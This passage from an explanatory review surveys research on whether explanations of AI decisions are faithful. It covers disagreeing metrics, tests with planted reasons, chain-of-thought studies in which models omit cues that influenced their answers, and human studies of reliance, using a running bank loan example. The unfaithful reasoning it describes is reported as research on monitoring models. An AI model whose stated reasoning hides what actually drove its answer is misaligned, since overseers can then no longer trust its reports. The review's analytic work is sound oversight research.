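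*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) is the closest thing to a practical reply. It scored the texts on questions with known answers. Mossing had also worked on the original paper. In one test, Qwen3-8B answered a multiple-choice question wrongly after a misleading hint, and a judge used the verbalizer's text to decide whether the hint had caused the error. The researchers knew whether it had because they had also run the question without the hint. Performance on this test improved over the first 100 training steps and then levelled off, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. On two other tests, performance fell in later training even as the reconstruction continued to improve.

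Bazzani and Mossing also added a short final stage of training that rewards true claims and penalizes false ones. This made the texts substantially more accurate, but only for claims that a judge could check against the passage. The training does not directly test claims about why the model acted.

Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for those claims. Some of the claims should be tested in a way that could refute them, such as by an intervention. Statements about what a state does should appear separately from statements about what the state is. Users should also see the error rate for checkable claims and assume that the rate for uncheckable ones is at least as high, with stricter standards where a mistake would be more serious.

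They suggest using the reconstructor to make the interventions less work. The bank's engineers could change "is about to refuse her because of it" to "is about to overlook it" and rebuild the activations from both versions. If the two reconstructions are the same, the reconstruction score provides no support for that clause, and the engineers should mark it as unverified. If they differ, the engineers can add the difference to the assistant's activations, generate new drafts, and count the refusals. Fewer refusals would be evidence for the clause, provided that random changes of the same size did not have the same effect. An unchanged count would be harder to interpret, because the technique worked only about half the time when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to alter a rhyme that Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to have planned.

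## Whether the faithfulness metrics measure faithfulness

Researchers have no independent record of a model's reasons, so they cannot check a faithfulness metric against the truth. They can compare metrics with each other, because two metrics that rank the same explanations in opposite orders cannot both measure faithfulness correctly. They can also build cases where they know an explanation is false and see whether a metric scores it below a true one.

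### Opposite rankings without measurement error

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if the metrics rank at least one pair of explanations for the same model output in opposite orders. Ties and differences of scale do not count.

Suppose another applicant's form contains four unfavourable facts: a missed payment, high repayments, an employment gap and a short credit history. One explanation of her refusal names the repayments and the gap. Another names the gap and the short history. The engineers delete facts two at a time and get the following results, which keep the proportions of a case that Shanklin and colleagues use in their proof:

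| Facts left in the prompt | Probability of the refusal |
|---|---|
| All four | 0.80 |
| Repayments and gap | 0.28 |
| Gap and short history | 0.24 |
| Missed payment and short history | 0.20 |
| Missed payment and repayments | 0.04 |

The first explanation consists of the repayments and the gap, and the second consists of the gap and the short history. The second scores better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better, with 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76 against 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The first scores better on sufficiency, where lower is better, with 0.80 − 0.28 = 0.52 against 0.80 − 0.24 = 0.56.

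These figures contain no noise, and the model behaves sensibly, since adding an unfavourable fact never makes a refusal less likely. Deleting the gap and the short history lowers the likelihood of a refusal more because the two remaining facts hardly support one by themselves.

A third explanation scores best on infidelity. In the same case, deleting one fact at a time lowers the probability by 0.48 for the missed payment, 0.12 for the repayments, 0.08 for the gap and 0.04 for the short history. If infidelity is calculated on single deletions, attribution scores equal to these four drops are perfect. The two highest-scoring facts are then the missed payment and the repayments, but that pair does worse than both of the other pairs on comprehensiveness (0.56) and sufficiency (0.76).

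### The choices inside a metric

To locate the source of such disagreements, Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight metrics in a common form with three parts. A metric needs a set of comparisons between the original input and altered ones, a rule for which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and a way of combining the results. Five of the eight look like this:

| Metric | Comparisons | Favourable response | Combination |
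|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Prompt without the named parts | The model's score falls | None needed |
| Sufficiency | Prompt with only the named parts | The score stays high | None needed |
| Deletion curve | Prompt after each deletion, highest-scoring part first | The score falls | Average |
| Infidelity | Prompts with random changes | The fall equals the one the attribution predicts | Average squared error |
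| Faithfulness correlation | Prompts without random sets of parts, all the same size | The fall is larger where the attribution predicts a larger one | Correlation |

A difference in any of the three parts can change a ranking. Comprehensiveness and the deletion curve reward the same response and differ only in the comparisons. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation both measure how well predicted falls match actual ones. However, doubling every attribution score leaves the correlation unchanged but can make infidelity much worse.

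These choices are open because a highlight can mean more than one thing. Colouring the sentence about repayments could mean that the refusal depends on the repayments, or that the repayments are enough to produce it. Whoever picks the metric decides which of these meanings to test. The scheme covers only highlights and attribution scores, and leaves out tests that retrain the model.

### Two metrics for written explanations

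The disagreement is just as easy to find for written explanations, and researchers have measured how often it occurs. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) had four language models explain their answers on six datasets, including commonsense questions, sarcasm detection and school mathematics, and applied two published faithfulness metrics to the explanations.

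One of them is a composite score, the average of three parts:

- the share of questions generated from the explanation that the explanation can answer
- whether the model changes its answer when it reads a version of the explanation rewritten to support a different one
- how often the model recognizes that information is missing after the deletion of words it had called important

The researchers labelled an explanation faithful if its composite score was at or above the 75th percentile for its dataset. In the other metric, an edit test, the model makes the smallest edit to its explanation that would support another answer, then answers the question from the edited text. The explanation counts as faithful if the model switches to that answer.

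Averaged over all models and datasets, the two labels differed for 50.4 per cent of the explanations. The rate ranged from 36 to 67 per cent across combinations of model and dataset. Two unrelated labels would differ half the time if either divided the explanations evenly, so there is little sign that these two measure the same thing.

Some of the disagreement comes from the cut-off, so changing it would change the 50 per cent figure. On the mathematics problems, the composite score labelled at least 48 per cent of explanations faithful. A cut-off at the 75th percentile should let through about a quarter, so many scores must have tied at that value. Nearly all the disagreements on that dataset were explanations that passed on the composite score and failed the edit test, while on questions about cause and blame, most failed on the composite score and passed the edit test.

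Both metrics also mainly test how a model uses an explanation it is given. A model could follow an edited explanation perfectly and still have reached its original answer through reasoning that its original explanation didn't describe. Dhaini and colleagues accept that neither metric reveals the model's hidden reasoning.

They also tested whether the more faithful explanations were more useful to a model. Each model's prompt included six solved examples with explanations, and the researchers measured its accuracy on new questions. Compared with choosing examples at random, choosing those with the highest-scoring explanations raised accuracy by 1.0 percentage point using the composite score and 0.9 points using the edit test. Choosing those with the lowest-scoring explanations lowered it by 3.5 and 4.1 points, respectively.

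Mathematics accounts for much of this apparent, modest link between faithfulness and usefulness. On that dataset, the explanations that did worst on the edit test lowered accuracy by 38 points. On the other five datasets, the worst explanations raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points, compared with 1.1 points for the best, and had the better result on four of the five.

The examples were also questions that the model had first answered wrongly before writing explanations for the correct answers. Those explanations do not describe how it reached its own answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether faithful explanations are useful.

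### Planting the reasons

A stronger test needs explanations whose faithfulness is known in advance. Given pairs of one faithful and one unfaithful explanation of the same output, the diagnosticity of a metric is

diagnosticity = pairs in which the faithful explanation gets the higher score / all pairs

Chan and colleagues introduced this measure in 2022 for attribution methods and used random scores as the unfaithful explanations. Random words would not work for written explanations, because they do not explain anything. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) instead change the facts stored in the model and call their version of the measure causal diagnosticity.

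Their example uses the question "Is Paris the capital of France?" They make one copy of a model in which Berlin is the capital of France and another in which London is. Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because London is the capital of France" is fluent and leads to the same answer as the Berlin copy's, but it misstates that copy's reason. A metric passes on the Berlin copy if it scores the Berlin explanation above the London one.

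In the main experiments, the researchers made each edit by adding the new fact to the prompt and telling the model to use it. They wrote the explanations in advance so that each one mentioned the edited fact. The tests covered simple facts, analogies, counting the objects in a category, and questions that require several steps.

Four of the metrics alter a chain of thought and measure how much the probability of the answer changes. Early answering cuts off a third of the chain, filler tokens replaces it with dots, and adding mistakes inserts an error. Paraphrasing rewords the chain, and there a stable answer counts as faithful. CC-SHAP compares the parts of the prompt that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation. The remaining two are simulatability, with a small language model as the reader, and the insertion test described earlier, with random words. Each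 cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen2.5-7B and then for Gemma 2 9B:

| Metric | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.29 | 0.49, 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82, 0.28 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.52, 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.51 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.51, 0.54 |
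| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.48, 0.56 |
| Simulatability | 0.01, 0.08 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Insertion test | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |

Choosing at random would give 0.50. Paraphrasing was the most dependable and scored significantly above chance in five of the eight tests, but its best score was 0.61, so even then it failed on about two pairs in five. No metric scored significantly above chance on the multi-step questions.

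Some results are well below chance, which noise alone does not explain. On simple facts, the filler tokens metric scored the faithful explanation higher in 82 per cent of pairs with Qwen but only 28 per cent with Gemma. This may be because the metric counts a change in confidence in either direction. If a false explanation lowers the model's confidence in its answer, deleting the explanation restores that confidence, and the metric counts the change as a sign of faithfulness.

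The zeros are misleading because the formula counts a tie as a failure, and simulatability and the insertion test usually give both explanations the same score. If a metric ties on 96 pairs out of 100, is right on three and wrong on one, its diagnosticity is 0.03, but it would be 0.51 if each tie counted as half. Zaman and Srivastava also found that graded versions of the metrics always beat yes-or-no versions. For example, the graded version of filler tokens scored 0.82 on facts, while the yes-or-no version scored 0.01. Part of that advantage comes from how the formula counts ties. A metric that nearly always ties is still of little use for choosing between explanations, but it does not systematically favour the false one.

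The effect of model size on diagnosticity varied by task. From the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen to the 72-billion-parameter version, the diagnosticity of paraphrasing rose from 0.74 to 0.94 on counting but fell from 0.71 to 0.40 on analogies.

### Whether the edits changed the reasons

All of this assumes the edit gave the model the intended reason. If the Berlin copy answered no for some other reason, the Berlin explanation would be as false as the London one, and a metric's failure to separate them would not show a flaw in the metric.

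Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits with perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. An edited model should have lower perplexity on the explanation that fits its edit than on the one that does not. It did for nearly all pairs on simple facts, for smaller majorities on counting and multi-step questions, and for fewer than half on analogies. The highest score in the table, 0.94 for CC-SHAP with Gemma, comes from analogies, so it is poor evidence that CC-SHAP works.

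Passing the check is not conclusive either. The prompt already contains the claim that Berlin is the capital of France, so the model will assign a high probability to a sentence that repeats it, whether or not it used the claim to answer. A more direct check would remove the edit, or replace it with "Paris is the capital of France", and see whether the answer changes to yes.

The researchers also repeated three of the tasks by editing the model's parameters. On facts, they report a correlation of 0.91 between the metrics' scores under the two editing methods and conclude that the choice of method makes little difference. But simulatability and the insertion test scored near zero both times, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Without those two, the correlation calculated from the published scores is −0.37, though this is based on only six pairs of scores. The score for filler tokens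 fell from 0.82 to 0.46. At least on simple facts, a metric's apparent quality depends heavily on how the experimenters planted the reason.

### Bad instruments or several relations

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness metrics disagree because they measure different relations between an explanation and a model, all of which are called "faithfulness". Faulty metrics could also produce disagreement, but the researchers' reconstructions reproduce each metric's rankings exactly, so the metrics would still disagree if everyone computed them perfectly. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims, which can depend on how the explanation is used.

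The argument is convincing for the removal metrics, and the four-fact case illustrates it. But the argument does not show that every published formula measures a relation worth knowing about. Shanklin and colleagues also leave open whether some choices, such as what replaces a deleted part, are part of a metric's definition or a source of measurement error.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) shows that faithfulness scores can differ both because methods test for different things and because they miss some acknowledgements. It compares three methods of deciding whether a chain of thought acknowledged a planted cue, using 10,276 cases in which the cue had influenced the model's answer. A search for set phrases gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4 per cent. Adding language-model judges to the search raised it to 82.6 per cent, and a separate judge, Claude Sonnet, gave 69.7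 per cent. For one model, two of the methods differed by 30.6 points. The Sonnet judge required the cue to contribute to the reasoning, so a mere mention was not enough, while the phrase search missed acknowledgements that were worded differently.

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to produce chains of thought that score well on one metric, then measured the others. The other scores should usually rise too if the metrics are noisy measures of one quantity, whereas about half should rise by chance if the metrics are unrelated. Among the four metrics that alter the chain, the others rose in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on another, or two thirds overall.

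The main exception was the paraphrasing score, which fell in eight of 12 cases when the researchers trained models to score better on adding mistakes. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of 12 scores would fall about one time in five. The pattern was clearer when they merged pairs of trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. All six merged models improved on early answering, adding mistakes and filler tokens but got worse on paraphrasing.

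Sun and colleagues suggest that the paraphrasing metric scores a model higher when its answer stays the same after a rewording that preserves meaning, whereas the other three score it higher when its answer changes after the chain is damaged. This is consistent with the metrics measuring several different relations. But the rise in those three metrics may not show greater faithfulness, because a model that had become more sensitive to any change in its text would produce the same results. Sun and colleagues do not claim that any of the metrics is valid.

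A third group of results shows that chains that omit a planted cue can still pass other tests of faithfulness. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) applied other metrics to chains that had failed the cue test. One metric makes the model forget the knowledge in a single reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains that could take this test passed it. Up to 60 per cent of the chains passed a filler-token test, but this is weak support because filler tokens had given erratic results in Zaman and Srivastava's own earlier benchmark.

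They argue that many of these chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful, meaning that the stated reasons did affect the answer and the cue is missing because a short text cannot include everything. To tell the two apart, they sampled many chains that followed the cue and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains mentions it. When the cue was a professor's opinion, this chance approached 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B with 16 chains but stayed below 0.5 for two other models. When the cue was hidden in metadata or in marks beside the answers, sampling more chains hardly raised the chance.

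The contrast between cues is informative because it separates influences that a model sometimes discloses from those it almost never does. The high figure is less informative about any single chain. If each chain has a 10 per cent chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 0.81, but a caseworker who reads only one chain would miss the influence nine times out of ten.

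None of these experiments fully separates the two readings, because the researchers did not know the complete rule behind each answer. The bank's engineers could get closer by giving two test copies of the assistant different rules. One copy refuses an applicant who has either high repayments or an employment gap, and the other refuses only an applicant who has both. The engineers confirm that the copies obey by trying applicants with one problem each. They then take an applicant with both problems and an explanation that names only the repayments:

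| Rule | Without the repayments | With only the repayments | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either problem | Refusal | Refusal | Bad | Good |
| Both problems | No refusal | No refusal | Good | Bad |

Two sound metrics should disagree about this explanation under both rules, in the directions the table shows. Such disagreement is evidence that they measure different relations. If the explanation scores well on comprehensiveness under the "either" rule, perhaps because the deletion makes the form look incomplete, then comprehensiveness is a bad metric for this task.

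On present evidence, each reading is right about some of the metrics. The removal metrics for highlights do measure different relations, though deletion can distort each of them. The metrics for written explanations are more likely to be bad instruments, because their diagnosticity is near chance and their results depend on the choice of judge and cut-off.

### Checks before reporting a score

An operator can run most of the necessary checks on its own task before it puts a faithfulness score in a report:

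- State the claim under test, along with the comparisons, the favourable response and the method of combination. "Faithfulness: 0.84" is uninterpretable without them.
- Test the metric on planted reasons. The bank can write one test policy that refuses applicants for employment gaps and another that refuses them for high repayments, then use applicants with both problems. An explanation that cites the gap is faithful only under the first policy. The engineers should first confirm that removing the gap from the form stops the refusals under that policy.
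- Count wins, ties and losses separately, and use enough pairs. With 100 pairs and no ties, a worthless metric will score between 0.40 and 0.60 about 95 per cent of the time.
- Score random highlights or an empty explanation as well, for the same reason that scores for feature descriptions need a rule that ignores the description.
- Repeat the measurement with another judge, another random seed and another way of removing text. If the results vary by more than the difference between two tools, the metric cannot rank those tools.
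- Check any language-model judge against human labels, as with grounding scores. In the second paper by Zaman and Srivastava, the judge agreed with their own labels 80 per cent of the time, so a difference of a few points between two models could easily come from the judge.
- Report a metric that tests a different claim beside the main one, without averaging the two. Under the "either" and "both" rules, an average of comprehensiveness and sufficiency would hide the one thing the pair can show, which is whether the named reason was enough for the refusal or only necessary to it.

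## Whether better scores mean better human understanding and decisions

Suppose the bank finds a faithfulness metric that passes all these checks, and one highlighting tool scores 0.90 on it and another 0.80. The engineers can conclude that caseworkers will do better with the higher-scoring tool only if higher scores go with better human performance. The bank also needs to know whether caseworkers do better with highlights than without them, because if they don't, it needs neither tool. Explanations might help people on average even if the scores don't predict which ones help most, so the bank needs separate evidence for each question.

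### Heat map scores and human accuracy

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested the link between scores and human performance with an image classifier. In their main experiment, 320 laypeople saw a photograph with the classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Some of them also saw a heat map of the pixels that had contributed most to the label. The researchers scored the heat maps with three common metrics, which all measure how well the highlighted area matches a box a person drew around the object.

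The correlation between these scores and people's accuracy was 0.15 to 0.22 for one heat map method on photographs of many kinds of objects. It was between −0.12 and 0.07 for the same method on photographs of dog breeds, and for another method on both sets of photographs. People often judged the label correctly even when the heat map missed the object, because they could see what was in the picture.

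This is limited evidence against faithfulness metrics, because overlap with a human-drawn box mainly tests plausibility, as it does for image generators. The correlations also cover only photographs that the classifier labelled correctly, so they can't show whether a better heat map helps people catch the classifier's mistakes.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested attribution methods with 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios. Participants studied a classifier's decisions along with heat maps, then predicted its decisions on new images. The methods' usefulness varied widely across the scenarios. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the experiments as finding no clear link between the methods' faithfulness scores and the accuracy of these predictions. On some datasets, people did worse with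 the methods that scored higher.

Baer and colleagues point out that the methods in such comparisons also differ in the complexity and appearance of their heat maps, so a faithful heat map may help people less than a tidier one just because it is cluttered. The differences in score were also often small. They cite three other experiments in which people were deliberately given wrong explanations, and accuracy fell. Very bad explanations can therefore do harm, but an operator usually has to choose between tools that are all partly right.

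### Highlights with a known amount of error

To isolate the effect of correctness, Baer and colleagues built a task with a known correct explanation. They showed 200 people jagged curves that a simulated AI had assigned to Class A or Class B, depending on whether a particular stretch of the curve was a peak or a valley. The rest of each curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, which made the decisive stretch hard to find without help. A heat map marked where to look but did not show which class the AI had chosen.

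Each participant belonged to one of four groups. One group saw a highlighted region that fully overlapped the decisive stretch. For the other three, the researchers shifted the region so that the overlap was 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Participants predicted the AI's decisions on 20 practice curves with feedback, then on 20 test curves without it. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

| Overlap with the decisive stretch | Average accuracy | People who could name the AI's rule |
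|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 per cent than at 100. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive because the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. With results this variable, the study would have needed about 125 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 6.6 points.

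Between 70 and 55 per cent, the researchers could rule out a further fall in accuracy of 10 points or more. They interpret the pattern as a threshold below which explanations stop helping. But at 70 per cent, accuracy was already within 5 points of guessing, so it could hardly fall further, and a steady decline that levelled off near guessing would look much the same.

The averages also hide large differences between people. With fully correct highlights, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, while many others stayed near chance. With highlights that were 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Even a perfect highlight only shows people where to look, and they still have to work out what matters there.

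For the bank's two tools, this experiment supports avoiding very inaccurate highlights, but it does not show that a score of 0.90 is better than one of 0.80. The experiment's 85 per cent measures overlap with a known region, and nobody has established how that corresponds to a score based on deleting text. Every participant saw a heat map, so the experiment can't show whether a poor highlight is worse than none.

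All three of these studies concern classifiers. For generated text, researchers have tended to validate metrics against other judgments instead. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025), for example, proposes a method for explaining hallucinations and a metric for faithfulness. The metric's scores agreed closely with language models' ratings of 100 explanations and with a small, informal study of people. The method's explanations also correlated at 0.89 with the model's own chain of thought. These results show that the metric gives high scores to explanations that judges find faithful, which is close to measuring plausibility, and that the explanations match a chain of thought that may itself be unfaithful. None of these comparisons involves a person using an explanation to do a task. Dhaini and colleagues related faithfulness scores to a model's task performance, but most of the link came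 from one dataset.

### Decisions with model-written explanations

There is more evidence on whether written explanations help people make decisions. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, report one of the largest benefits. They gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, and chose the questions so that six answers were right and four were wrong. Students who saw only the answers scored 48.5 per cent, while those who also saw the model's explanations scored 72.5 per cent.

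A group's accuracy depends on how often it agrees with the model's correct answers and how often it recovers from the wrong ones by choosing the correct answer instead:

accuracy = 0.6 × agreement with correct answers + 0.4 × recovery from wrong answers

answers only: 0.6 × 0.625 + 0.4 × 0.275 = 0.485

answers and explanations: 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.725

Of the 24-point gain, 16 points came from following the model when it was right and 8 from correcting it when it was wrong. Blind trust could have produced only the 16 points, and it would have capped accuracy at 60 per cent, the model's own score. Only the group with model-written explanations beat that score, and these students still failed to correct more than half of the model's mistakes. Each group had only 20 students, and the paper prints the same test statistic for accuracy and for recovery, which may be an error.

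Explanations gave no such benefit on visual puzzles in which people find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Among 100 students, those without AI help solved 24.6 per cent of the puzzles, while the four groups that saw an AI's answers solved 53.5 to 60.5 per cent. These four groups did not differ significantly, whether they saw the answer alone or with a written explanation, a heat map or the probability of each option. In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times. Their accuracy was 37.0 per cent unaided, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after seeing an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

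Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found no gain in accuracy either. Their 320 participants used a short table of facts to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Neither having an explanation nor its style made a significant difference to accuracy.

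Explanations did affect reliance, meaning how often people followed the model's prediction, but only neutral explanations raised it significantly compared with showing the prediction alone. Extremely persuasive explanations may have put people off, and they slowed decisions considerably. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which would explain why people did not become more accurate even though they followed a mostly accurate model more often.

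Besides an explanation, a chatbot can show a confidence level or sources beside its answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested these displays on 5,151 American adults who use AI at least monthly. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medication. Some screenshots included a confidence label, a percentage or source icons. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was correct.

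People rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those marked as low confidence 3.62. They also rated correct answers 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. The meaningless confidence markings therefore affected ratings as much as correctness did, though both effects were small. Differences between the types of display were even smaller, and they disappeared from trust ratings once people learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment measured impressions of a single screenshot, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have acted on the answer.

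Users may also misunderstand confidence figures. In interviews with eight AI users, some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was correct, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. Several switched between interpretations during the interview. A caseworker who sees "faithfulness: 85%" beside a draft might find that figure at least as hard to interpret.

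### Whether it matters that readers can check

One possible reason for these mixed results is that an explanation helps only if the reader can check it. In the best test of this idea, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from conservation articles. On average, 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw only a language model's explanation of the answer.

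The published averages for accuracy and acceptance make it possible to calculate roughly how each group did on correct and incorrect answers:

| Support | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
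| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | 98% | 41% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw only the explanation missed well over half of the errors. This fits the idea that checking matters, since people who saw the paragraphs could compare the answer with the source, while those who saw only the explanation had to rely on another model's account of it.

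However, the explanations usually argued for the answer, because the researchers had prompted the model to justify it. For the other kind of support, participants read that a different AI would say whether it thought the answer was correct. A neutral explanation might have done less harm. Irons and colleagues also excluded articles for which people had hardly opened the supporting material, so their results describe readers who at least looked at it, which busy caseworkers might not do.

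The other studies partly fit this pattern. Explanations helped with LSAT questions, which contain everything needed to test an argument about them. They did not help people predict whether a particular student would pass, which nobody can confirm from a table of facts. The visual puzzles fit less well, because they are also fully checkable in principle. However, checking an explanation of one may take as much effort as solving the puzzle, since the reader has to translate sentences back into shapes and positions. The explanations may also have been poor, since the researchers had to help the model count shapes in some of them.

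Participants' prior knowledge may have affected the results of a study by Nguyen and colleagues. Instead of a heat map, some participants saw three training photographs with the same label as the classifier's answer. If the classifier wrongly called a bird a lorikeet, they could see that real lorikeets looked different. These examples raised accuracy from 72.4 to 76.1 per cent on photographs of varied objects, but lowered it from 61.7 to 57.2 per cent on dog breeds, which few laypeople can tell apart. Both sets included images the researchers had altered to fool the classifier. On unaltered dog photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs, the examples helped.

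A checkable explanation therefore helps only if the reader has the relevant knowledge and checking takes less effort than doing the task alone. These conditions don't explain every result. LSAT explanations written by human experts should have been as easy to check as the model's, yet students who saw them scored only 55.5 per cent. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their two tasks differed in the models, explanations and probabilities as well as the subject, so they can't identify the cause. No study here varied how easily readers could check an explanation while keeping everything else the same.

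The explanation may help the caseworker judge whether the letter is sound, because she can quickly check that repayments are 43 per cent of income and that the policy's limit is 40. She cannot check whether the repayments made the assistant refuse. The LSAT explanations could help students similarly by setting out an argument they could assess, whether or not the model had used it. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that better performance is no evidence of faithfulness.

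### Why satisfaction is a poor substitute

Asking people whether they liked an explanation is much easier than testing what they can do with it. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, show what asking alone can miss. They taught 189 Americans to choose the best age to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. During ten practice problems, one group saw only the correct answers. Another also received informative explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A third received empty explanations, such as that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits for this person.

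In a test without explanations, people who had earlier received informative explanations had an average error of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for those who had received empty ones and 2.87 for those who had received none. The informative group's error was significantly smaller than the empty group's but not significantly smaller than that of the group with no explanations, although the informative group did earn significantly larger bonuses for accuracy. Yet people were equally satisfied with the agent that gave the explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. A bank that compared two tools by satisfaction could easily choose the one that taught its staff nothing. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the result does not show how often models produce empty ones.

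Higher satisfaction with the practice section was correlated with lower error in the test (−0.39), as were higher ratings of how much the explanations had helped (−0.32). Satisfaction with the agent had almost no correlation with error (−0.07). People gave these ratings after the test, which had shown them their errors and bonuses, so they may have been reporting how well they had done.

In the experiment with curves, 59 per cent of the people shown fully correct highlights agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 37 per cent of those shown the least accurate highlights, although that group did hardly better than guessing. Participants' ratings had some correlation with their accuracy when the highlights were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but the correlation was mostly close to zero when they were not. An operator would therefore learn least from ratings when an explanation is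 misleading.

Irons and colleagues found something similar. People who saw only the model's explanations gave their support the highest average rating for usefulness and trusted the AI's answers most, but they caught the fewest errors. The LSAT explanations that helped most did also get the highest ratings, but the bank cannot tell from ratings alone whether explanations are helping. Confidence is unreliable in the same way, as shown by the visual puzzles and by Hong and Roth's test, where people predicted a model's answers from its self-explanations.

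### Measuring reliance on a whole letter

Most of these studies gave people a question with a few possible answers, so they could measure reliance by counting how often people chose the model's answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain why this is harder with generated text. Agreement also counts cases in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. Researchers can avoid this by recording an answer before the person sees the AI's, then counting how often the person switches. For numerical estimates, they can use the weight of advice:

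weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (AI's estimate − initial estimate)

If a caseworker would lend £4,000 but settles on £5,500 after the assistant suggests £6,000, the weight is 1,500/2,000 = 0.75. This is harder to calculate for letters, because caseworkers don't write their own letter before reading the assistant's draft, and they may accept its facts but reject its tone. If they ask for several redrafts, an early suggestion can also influence everything that follows.

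Ibrahim and colleagues propose edit distance as one alternative, which measures how much of the draft a person changes. It is easy to compute but can be badly misleading. A caseworker who changes "cannot" to "can" in a 200-word letter has altered 0.5 per cent of the words and reversed the decision. Another who rewrites every sentence in a kinder tone may have accepted the decision without considering it.

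It is more informative to break the letter into parts and record which ones the caseworker accepts. For the bank, these could be the decision, the stated ground, the figure, the policy clause and the date for reapplying. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest controlled tests with planted errors. Suppose the engineers prepare 100 test drafts, with 500 parts in all, and plant errors in 50 of them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
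|---|---|---|
| Planted errors left in the letter | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Correct parts changed for the worse | 45 of 450 | 9 of 450 |
| Parts correct in the final letters | 87% | 92% |

Overall accuracy is higher with the explanations, but caseworkers now miss 60 per cent of the errors instead of 40 per cent, and a wrong refusal may matter far more than a needless edit. The bank should report missed errors and needless edits separately, both overall and for each part of the letter. It can also log whether caseworkers open the policy before they approve a draft. If they miss many errors and rarely open the policy, that would suggest they rely on the assistant too much. If they open it often and still miss many errors, the explanations or the policy may be hard to use.

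When advice has no single right answer, as in open-ended tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance by its outcome. By their standard, someone who relies on the model and does not achieve the intended result has relied on it too much. This can count bad luck as bad judgment, since a sound loan can still default.

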